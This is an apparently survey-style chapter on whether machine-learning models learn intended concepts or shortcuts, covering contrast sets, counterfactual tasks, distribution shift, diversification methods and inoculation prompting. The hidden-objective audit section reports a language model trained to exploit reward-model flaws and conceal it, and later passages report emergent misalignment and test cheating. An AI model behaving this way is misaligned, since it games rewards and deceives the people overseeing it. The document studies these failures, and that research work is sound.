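In language tests, a small edit can also separate a shared concept from a match. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts take items from ten existing tests and change as little as possible so that the right answer changed. For example, replacing "forks" with "meatballs" in "We ate spaghetti with forks" makes the last two words describe the spaghetti instead of the eating. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

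Because the edit is small, most of the features that happen to accompany the answer stay in place. When a pair of items has two possible answers, a model that relies on one of those features gives both versions the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, but it never gets both right. Gardner and colleagues therefore also report contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model answers every version correctly. The table gives the results for five of the ten tests, each with a model that was at or near the best at the time.

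| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review favourable? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Answer a question about numbers in a text* | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| What does a phrase such as "with forks" describe? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

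\* The scores on items give partial credit.

In the last row, each phrase had two plausible attachments, so independent guesses would have got both versions right 25% of the time. The parser, a program that analyses grammar, got both right only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues infer that it almost always chose the same attachment for a given verb and noun, whatever phrase followed.

The researchers advise against consulting a model while editing, because the items would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They also say contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that a model doesn't follow the correct boundary near some item, but a pass can't confirm that it does, since nobody can write every possible edit. By the odds calculation, a pass is slightly more informative than that, because it counts against every rival that ignores the edited detail, though it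 leaves the odds against all other rivals unchanged. HANS, the set of sentence pairs on which the hundred BERTs diverged, was informative because its makers had a particular rival in mind.

Passing is weaker evidence of a shared concept if the model trained on the same kind of edit. The policy-reading model faced pairs whose two versions differed in one condition, such as whether an exception applied. At first, it chose the right action in both versions only 30% of the time. After further training on such pairs, it got both right 98.7% of the time. The test used new rules but a familiar kind of edit, so the pairs had become much more like ordinary cases. The model only partly handled types of rule absent from training, and that result is a better guide to what it learned.

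Some edits should not change a model's output. Srivastava and colleagues made edits of this kind to answers when they tested reward models. A model can pass a test made up only of such edits by always giving the same output. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) also includes edits that should change the output. It generates small sets of facts, rules and priorities, computes the right answer with a solver, and then makes four variants of each set. In an invented example, staff may enter a laboratory, anyone with a fever may not, and the fever rule takes priority. The model is asked whether Ann, a staff member with a fever, may enter.

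| Version | Right answer | A model that always answers "no" | A model that checks only for a fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | no |
| Same statements in a different order | no | no | no |
| Irrelevant fact added about the canteen | no | no | no |
| Ann no longer has a fever | yes | no | yes |
| The staff rule takes priority | yes | no | no |

Both crude models still answer correctly after the edits that preserve the answer. One fails when the fever is removed, and the other fails only when the priority changes. *NormWorlds-CF* also keeps all variants of an original item together in either the training set or the test set, and reserves some types of structure for testing. If the variants were split up, a model could be trained on four members of a family and tested on the fifth.

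Testers have to allow for random errors when a model's answer changes after an edit that should not matter. If a model errs at random on 5% of two-answer items, it will give different answers to two equivalent versions of an item 9.5% of the time. A higher rate suggests that the edited feature affects its answers.

### Addition in base 9

Testers can also keep the items the same and change the rules of the task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and guitar chords on a retuned guitar. In another task, the model adds two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 and 82 in base 9. A model that understands carrying should be able to do both, but one that has learned only the familiar sums will answer 81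 even in base 9. A careful tester leaves out sums that have the same answer in both bases, such as 23 + 14 = 37, which make up about a quarter of randomly chosen two-digit sums in base 9.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, worked step by step and got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap might come from difficulty, for instance because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. But GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. It got 60.2% right in base 8, and it is hard to see why base 8 would be so much easier than base 9 unless the model had trained on more examples of it.

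In the programming task, including ordinary problems made the drop in performance look smaller. GPT-4 had to write programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Its success rate on all 164 problems fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. On the 53 problems where the program for ordinary Python would give wrong results under the new numbering, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

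But GPT-4 did more than recite. Its scores on the altered tasks were mostly well above chance, and within a task it tended to do better on altered versions of the items that were easier for it in the original. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite, which is another case of a blend.

Researchers have disagreed about how well models handle altered rules. Two commentaries cited failures on puzzles with a scrambled alphabet as evidence against the claim that language models can reason by analogy. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied with evidence that the models can solve the scrambled versions too.

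More recent tests have models work out the consequences of a change to the world. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of six leading models, but neither came close to a perfect score. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. Long, open-ended answers can go wrong in many ways, so this test is better evidence of how well models reason from an unfamiliar premise than of which rival concept they might have.

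### New data from somewhere else

Unlike these designs, a naturally shifted test set doesn't require anyone to think of a rival, or even of a detail worth changing. Researchers collect new cases from another place, time or source and measure how well models do on them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes about the mildest shift possible. The researchers closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Accuracy fell noticeably on both, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

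In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same close relationship across many models and several larger shifts, including those in satellite images and wildlife photographs. It held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. A developer facing such a shift could reasonably choose the model that scores best on familiar data.

The best-scoring model may not have the intended concept. If every model in the comparison relies on the same rival concept, their scores can still all fall on one line. The line may also reflect general skill on ordinary cases. If 2% of the new cases are diagnostic, replacing the rival concept with the intended one improves accuracy by only about two points, which is easy to miss among models that differ by 20 points.

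Miller and colleagues report that the relationship is weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes real data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar cases did worse on new ones. One would expect this when a rival is useful on familiar cases, as the background was in the Waterbirds pictures. Teney and colleagues warn that researchers who use familiar data to choose which models to study will discard the models needed to see the pattern.

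Mislabelled training data can reverse the relationship too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) uses handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the label. When some training labels were wrong and the models were trained until they fit all of the wrong labels, models with higher accuracy on familiar digits had lower accuracy on digits whose colour predicted the label less reliably. When the labels were correct or training stopped early, the two accuracies rose together.

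A low score on a shifted set may only mean that the new cases are harder. *OODBench* (2026) describes a statistical check for this. The check measures how much the accuracy of each of nine models drops on the shifted images, then compares that pattern with the drops on 1,000 random samples of hard images from a familiar source. If the pattern lies outside the range of those samples, difficulty alone is a poor explanation. The check can't identify what about the new images lowered accuracy.

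### Lack of skill or a different concept?

The main objection to testing models on strange cases is that they may fail for lack of skill rather than because they have learned a different concept. A person who understands addition, for example, may still make mistakes in base 9.

Recording which wrong answer a model gives, and not only that it was wrong, helps to distinguish an unskilled model with the intended concept from a model with the rival concept. Suppose a diagnostic item has four options, one of which is the rival concept's answer. Suppose also that an unskilled model with the intended concept gets 40% of such items right and picks each wrong option 20% of the time, while a model with the rival concept picks the rival's answer 95% of the time and each of the others about 1.7% of the time. If the model under test gives the rival's answer, the odds for the rival concept rise by a factor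 of almost five. If it gives one of the other wrong answers, the odds for the intended concept rise by a factor of 12.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered pictures such as a dog with five legs and an Adidas logo with four stripes. Averaged over seven kinds of picture, the models were right 17% of the time, and about 76% of all their answers matched the familiar fact, such as that dogs have four legs. The models had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, which confirms that they recognised the subjects but is weak evidence that they could count, because anyone who knows that dogs have four legs can answer without counting. Masking the background gave better evidence of this skill. It raised accuracy by 21 points without changing the number of things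 to count, so the models had been capable of more than their original scores suggested.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has a normal picture and an altered one that differs only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. People saw each picture for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Sonnet 5 had the highest model score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, well below the best open model's 64.6%.

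When the models made errors, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. With four options, random errors would do so about a third of the time. Some of these errors could be simple miscounts, because undercounting a five-legged dog's legs by one also gives four. Counting skill clearly played some part, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when there were two things to count to 20% when there were seven or more. But poor counting alone would not explain why the models were far more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing than when the picture contained extra ones.

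An average near 50% again suggests that the models count some parts and recall the number for others. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that the pictures might be altered and that they should count only what they saw, accuracy rose by just 4.3 points. The main test was run with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average, but the paper does not report the effect for GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, so those two may do better in normal use.

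Another control checks whether editing the items made them harder. Gardner and colleagues took four of their own tests, with different researchers writing and answering the items. They did about as well on edited film reviews as on the originals (93.9% and 94.3%), and their largest drop on any of the four tests was 6.8 points. So the edits did not make the items much harder for people, although items that are easy for people may be hard for models.

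Wu and colleagues checked whether the models had understood the altered rules. For addition in base 9, they asked GPT-4 for the number that follows a given one in that base, and it was right 90% of the time. So most of its errors in addition didn't come from overlooking the instruction. When they also put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, while in base 10 it reached 99.9%. GPT-4 could therefore add in base 9 with examples, but didn't do so reliably without them. The examples may also have taught it some of what it lacked, so this control can't fully distinguish a skill the model already had from one it learned from the prompt.

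An image generator that fails to depict a world where gravity points left may understand the rule but be unable to draw the result. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) reduces this confounder with 198 prompts that call for very simple, symbolic pictures. Most of the models still scored poorly under altered rules. But models that followed the ordinary rules better also tended to follow the altered ones better, so at least part of the weakness is a general difficulty with following rules. The format of an answer can also confound results. In early trials for *NormWorlds-CF*, an answer could fail because of bad reasoning, bad formatting or excessive length, so the researchers switched to a short record with five fields.

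The table sets out how much each design can establish, assuming enough independent items and suitable controls.

| Design | What a pass establishes | What a fail establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out items | Good performance on cases from that source; no evidence between concepts that agree there | Some lack of skill or some wrong rule, without indicating which |
| Shape and texture in conflict | Shape prevails over texture, possibly because the model is bad at texture | Texture prevails, possibly because the image shows it more clearly |
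| Removing a cue | The model can do without that cue, though it may still use it | The model depends on the cue, or the altered image is too unfamiliar |
| Same patches, different object | The model uses the arrangement of parts | The model doesn't use the arrangement well enough to name both objects |
| Contrast sets | Rivals that ignore the edited detail are unlikely; others remain | The model's answers don't follow that detail, or the edited item is harder |
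| Edits that preserve the answer | The edited feature has little influence; a constant answer also passes | An irrelevant feature affects the answer, if changes exceed the rate expected from slips |
| Altered rules | The ability extends beyond the familiar version, unless the model practised the altered one | The ability is partly tied to the familiar version, or the altered task is harder |
| Naturally shifted test sets | Good performance in those conditions; rivals that often err there are unlikely | Something about the new cases causes errors, which may be difficulty or a rival |

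## How can an unnoticed rival concept be found and ruled out?

Researchers can write a diagnostic case only for a rival concept they already suspect, and errors on a naturally shifted test set don't show which rival, if any, caused them. They have therefore tried to automate the search for rivals, either by training networks to produce them or by having a language model guess them from the data.

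### Heads that must disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network to learn several rules at once. The network computes a shared summary of each image, and two or more small output layers, called heads, each predict a label from that summary. Suppose that every cow in the labeled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, and that the developers also have new, unlabeled photographs that mix animals and backgrounds. The method, DivDis, then works as follows:

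1. Each head learns to predict the labels of the labeled photographs.
2. At the same time, training pushes the heads' answers on the unlabeled photographs towards statistical independence.
3. After training, the method ranks the unlabeled photographs by how much the heads disagree about them, and a person labels the few at the top.
4. The method keeps the head that gets the most of those right.

The first two steps minimise a single loss:

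$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i;f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i).$$

*L* is the usual loss of head *f*<sub>*i*</sub> on the labeled data. *I* is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabeled data, which is zero when knowing one head's answers doesn't help predict the other's. *R* penalizes a head for giving nearly all the new photographs the same label. The two λs set how much each term counts.

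Lee and colleagues aim for independence because complete disagreement is too easy to achieve. One head could use exactly the same features as the other and still give the opposite answer on every new photograph, which would make its rule like grue.

On a version of the Waterbirds pictures where the background predicted the bird perfectly in the labeled data, DivDis with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. The better of two independently trained networks, selected in the same way, reached 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. With only four labels from the new data, DivDis beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. It did less well on the original CelebA faces, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. An earlier method reached 81.1%, but only when it was tuned using labels for every group.

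A person can sometimes choose between the heads without labeling anything new. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, then mapped which parts of a picture affected each head's answer. One head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. These maps may be the method's most useful output for someone who doesn't know what to suspect, because they show the rival concept.

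### The new cases have to separate the concepts

DivDis needs unlabeled photographs in which the animal is not on its usual background. If every new cow also stood on grass, a head that classified by animal and a head that classified by background would give identical answers, and training the heads to differ would push them towards some other pair of rules. The method would not help with the red pixel unless some of the unlabeled photographs had a yellow one.

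Even when the new cases separate the concepts, DivDis may work less well if the concepts match too often or too rarely. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often digit and vehicle matched in the unlabeled pictures. DivDis did best when they matched half the time. A similar method called D-BAT, which rewards outright disagreement, did best when they never matched. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the two concepts match in 90% of the new cases, heads that have learned them correctly will also agree in 90%, and DivDis penalises that agreement.

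Adding heads doesn't solve the problem. Imagine two unlabeled photographs, both of cows. Three heads could label them "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". No two heads agree on more than half of the photographs, yet none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues prove that, with *n* unlabeled cases, 2*n* − 1 heads can be this diverse without any of them doing better than chance. In their experiments, using more than two heads brought no meaningful gain, while replacing the best pretrained network with the second-best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points. Training the heads finds only rules that the network learns easily, so the method still depends on an inductive bias that makes the intended concept easy to learn.

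In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues tried to make the method less sensitive to the matching rate. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, trains the heads to disagree only on the new cases where they already disagree most. Developers must set a minimum for how often the concepts differ. Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did best of the methods compared when the concepts differed in 10% of the new cases. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when they differed in half the cases or more, but poorly when they differed in fewer. Daniels and colleagues can estimate the rate by watching the loss as they raise the minimum, though they call their cut-off somewhat ad hoc. They also concede that the heads may disagree over features unrelated to the intended concept.

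### A second attempt at the coin

This approach is generally called concept extrapolation, which means carrying a concept learned in one setting over to another where it has become ambiguous. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the *CoinRun* agent that runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin. After the usual training, their agent recorded images from 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward there. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the one for getting the coin. The agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen reward.

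| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Agent with ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement because the ACE agent scored 16.2 points above the simple program, while the ordinary agent scored only 3.6 above it. The ACE agent beat the ordinary agent by 12.6 points, but still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of the gain may come from practice on the new kind of level, which the ordinary agent didn't get. But practice at dodging monsters would not explain why the ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, in a situation where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

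### Guessing the rival and checking the guess

A rule found by a network's head may be hard to put into words. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method of removing a suspicious feature from a text to see whether the classifier relied on it, starts with patterns described in words. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on. For each pattern, it also writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "never". A computer can then check the pattern on the whole dataset.

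UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it is associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then tests the classifier on training examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier gives the associated label unusually often on these, a language model edits the pattern out of some examples. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the correct label is still the same. In the paper's audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label.

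Sentence pairs were far more likely to be contradictions when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this correlation.

The confirmed patterns can also replace the hand-made group labels that many corrections require. In a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or harmless, UNMASK's patterns corresponded to six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators marked, all but "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT's final layer on examples balanced across the patterns. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-made labels. On HANS, the sentence pairs that separate word overlap from grammar, the best correction raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, which is only 15 points above guessing.

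UNMASK can only find rival concepts that a line of code can express, so it misses topic, style, and any concept as broad as the harmful character that emerged from training on insecure code. When several patterns occur in the same text, the editor usually removes them together, so the effect measured for each pattern may be overstated.

### Correcting for a shortcut without retraining

Someone who has found a shortcut may be unable to retrain the model. Matton and colleagues, whose models judged solutions by the user's opinion and occupations by gender, also studied how to correct such a model from outside. Their method makes one copy of the text for each value of the shortcut, for instance one biography about a man and one about a woman that are otherwise the same. It puts each copy to the model and averages the answers:

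$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,M(x_s).$$

*x*<sub>*s*</sub> is the copy with shortcut value *s*, *M* is the model's probability for the label, and the weights *w*<sub>*s*</sub> add up to 1. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best weight for a value is the probability that that value accompanied this content in the training data. The trained model and unlabeled new texts do not, in general, determine that probability.

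In an invented example, a model gives a 99.4% probability that a biography describes an attorney when its subject is a man, and 32.1% when its subject is a woman. Both rows of the table are consistent with these probabilities.

| Men among attorneys in training | Men among paralegals in training | Correct probability once gender is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.28% | 49% |

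In the first row, "man" multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 19 (95 divided by 5) and "woman" divides them by 19, so the rest of the biography must support odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. In the second row, "man" multiplies the odds by 181 and "woman" roughly halves them, so the rest of the biography must support nearly even odds, or 49%. Choosing between 90% and 49% requires some knowledge of the model's training data, because testing the model on edited biographies can't show which is right.

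Equal weights give the wrong figure, 66%, in both rows. But Matton and colleagues also prove that any fixed weights rank the biographies correctly. An employer therefore doesn't need the training distribution to rank candidates, only to know how likely each one is to be an attorney.

With further assumptions, one can estimate the weights from the probability the model gives to each edited text. A version of the method that switches between estimated and equal weights raised the average AUC on the reversed test from 0.062 to 0.725 for mathematics and from 0.271 to 0.930 for occupations. The method requires knowing the shortcut and every value it can take.

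### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can find a rival concept without knowing what to look for. They first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws but not others, and not to reveal that it was doing so.

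The model then exploited flaws that this second stage had left out. A list of habits, one for each trained flaw (such as "put chocolate in recipes"), fits the second stage perfectly, and so does the general concept "do whatever reward models score highly". The held-out flaws are diagnostic cases, and the model's behaviour on them favours the general concept, because a list of trained habits gives no reason to exploit a flaw that isn't on it.

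Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used tools to examine the model's internal activity.

The exercise doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, since the same three teams had both. The data were also unusually helpful because they included documents that described the flaws. There would be no such documents for a rival concept that a model picked up by accident from ordinary text. Still, the fourth team's failure suggests that anyone who can judge a commercial model only by talking to it may miss its flaws.

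### Adding the missing cases

Once people know the rival concept, the most direct remedy is to train on cases that separate it from the intended one. In CoinRun, a small share of levels with misplaced coins did this. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned their models on data in which the shortcut was equally common under both labels. Average AUC on the reversed test was then 0.688 for mathematics and 0.938 for occupations, close to the results of the external correction.

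Most corrections of this type need someone to label the unwanted feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, all but one of which require such labels. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to influence which concept a model learns without changing the examples.

### Removing a concept's direction

A network represents each input internally as a long list of numbers, and some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of such lists. If *h* is the list and *v* is a direction of length 1, one can remove the concept by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

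$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) remove directions linked to an unwanted concept from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Strengthening that concept then can't reduce the loss, so training has to fit the examples in some other way. When they fine-tuned models on insecure code, removing directions linked to misalignment cut the rate of misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the training task.

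The result depends on finding a direction that the task doesn't need. Ravuru and Srivastava used a related technique to erase the directions of the patterns UNMASK had confirmed. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the online comments from 59.0% to 65.4%, but on MNLI it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points. A plausible reason is that the main shortcuts in MNLI, word overlap and negation, are also needed to decide whether one sentence entails another.

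### Asking for the unwanted trait

Another method, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions that accompany the training examples but not the answers. Two groups developed it at the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

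Without the instruction, the model can fit the Spanish answers only by learning to speak Spanish in general. The instruction adds another rule that fits them equally well, "speak Spanish when told to", which the model already follows before fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behavior. The same account explains why training on insecure code produced almost no misalignment when the user had asked for the code for a class.

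They also inoculated models against emergent misalignment, using "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three different datasets. Misaligned answers fell sharply in all three, and the models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on. The content of the instruction mattered, because a similar one that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it had no such effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against an ordinary spurious correlation. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others always scored 0, 1 or 2. They told the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. No training review broke the pattern, so the instruction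 replaced the diagnostic cases that would otherwise have been needed, but writing it required already knowing about the correlation with ambiance.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can ruin its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at keeping a model from learning to agree with users' mistakes. Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction usually works better if it strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to bring out misalignment in safety-trained models often fail, perhaps because the models refuse them.

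A more serious weakness is that inoculation teaches a model to do something when told to, so the model will still do it when a prompt resembles that instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models whose fine-tuning data led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. After inoculation, none did so under ordinary conditions, and misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2%. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. Some other prompts raised misaligned answers to 13%, higher than without inoculation. In a version of the experiment with a different training instruction, even a request to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character significantly increased misalignment.

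*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in two small models, prompts were most likely to bring the behaviour back when they put the model into an internal state like the one the training instruction had produced. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, so a tester can't reliably find such prompts by looking for similar wording. The evidence is correlational.

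Some researchers have tried replacing the instruction with an invented token that no user would type. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used one at an earlier stage of training, but the misaligned behaviour still appeared without the token. Every cue the researchers tested increased it, and prompts that negated the original instruction often did too. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) had more success against cheating on tests. On one dataset, no typed prompt brought back much of the cheating, but on another, typed descriptions of cheating did in two of three models. When the training data taught agreement with the user, models trained with the token agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt.

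## Do language models apply the concepts they can explain?

We can ask a language model to define a concept such as "haiku", which we can't do with an image classifier. A correct definition usually shows that a person has the intended concept, but it may not show this for a language model. Someone who can explain that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can normally also recognise one, write one and repair one that lacks a syllable. Examiners rely on this when they judge a student by a few questions, and so do developers when they give models exams written for people.

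### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, spell out what such exams assume. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives 1 to every valid definition or example and 0 to every invalid one. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*<sub>*h*</sub> the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that

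$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for all }x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

A keystone therefore contains a diagnostic case for every rival concept a person might have. It can be small because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Suppose the only mistakes people make about haiku are to think that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three-line poem is a haiku. Asking whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku would then expose both mistakes.

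A model might make a mistake that no person would, such as accepting the 5-7-5 pattern for haiku except in poems about snow. It would pass the one-question exam and still be wrong about many haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Potemkin legend. An exam designed for people is sure to work on models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

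The assumption has limits even for people. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* notes that exams favour people who are good at exams. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often pass by memorising definitions. It also objects that Mancoridis and colleagues offer no way to prove that a given set of questions is a keystone.

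### Defining and applying

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Do these two words form a slant rhyme? | about 27.5% |
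| Generate | Write a paradox about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 40% |
| Edit | Complete this haiku, which has a part missing | 40% |

The published rate for classification, 0.55, is twice the measured failure rate, because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1. The LessWrong post halves all three rates to undo this, but the other two were never doubled. So the two models with a rate of 1.00 for generating examples in game theory failed every time.

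Some of these tasks require much more than understanding the concept. One was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing). A person who understood Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake. GPT-4o failed 78% of the generation tasks in game theory but only 18% of those about biases.

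The answer key for the bias examples is also open to question. The examples were Reddit posts, and the correct classification was the one chosen by most of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of these examples, compared with 9% of those from game theory, where the answer follows from the definition. Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

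The experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues is good evidence that these models could define concepts they didn't reliably apply. The paper gives examples of mistakes that Mancoridis and colleagues think no person who understood the concept would make. But they didn't measure how people do on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much larger the gap is in models than in people.

A more demanding keystone required some correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better at getting ten out of ten further questions right. That standard is strict, though, since a model that was right 90% of the time would meet it only about 35% of the time.

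*CORE* (2025) describes a similar gap in mathematics. When a model failed an exercise, it could usually still explain the concept involved, such as linear independence, accurately. But solving an exercise also takes calculation and planning, so failing one is weaker evidence that a model can't apply a concept it can explain than misclassifying a haiku is.

A model that can define a term may still be unable to judge other people's definitions of it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models can tell when someone uses a term in the wrong context, but they don't reliably notice when a definition is incomplete, and they reject some correct definitions.

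### Does a model agree with itself?

A model that misapplies a concept may be consistently applying a rival concept, or it may have no stable concept. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own output in a separate conversation and asked whether it was an example. They call the rate of disagreement, doubled as before, the model's incoherence.

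GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 2% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at applying concepts overall, which the LessWrong post describes as puzzling. One possible explanation is that a model can choose examples it can classify confidently, whereas the researchers' examples included harder ones. Another is that DeepSeek-R1 consistently applies some slightly wrong concepts, and so would judge its own mistakes to be correct.

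Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the test to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. GPT-5.2 was close to the average on both. On the earlier scale, these averages correspond to an incoherence of 0.11 and 0.33, or 0.22 overall, which equals the average for the nine models tested in 2025. The models and concepts differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

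Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' consistency with their errors in medicine, using realistic cases in which physicians had confirmed that earlier models' answers were wrong. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of these mistakes. This is only an association, based on ten models, but it could arise because a model can apply a mistaken concept consistently. For example, a model that never counted poems about snow as haiku would write haiku about other subjects and then correctly classify them all as haiku, so its mistake would not make it inconsistent.

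### Right answers from unintended rules

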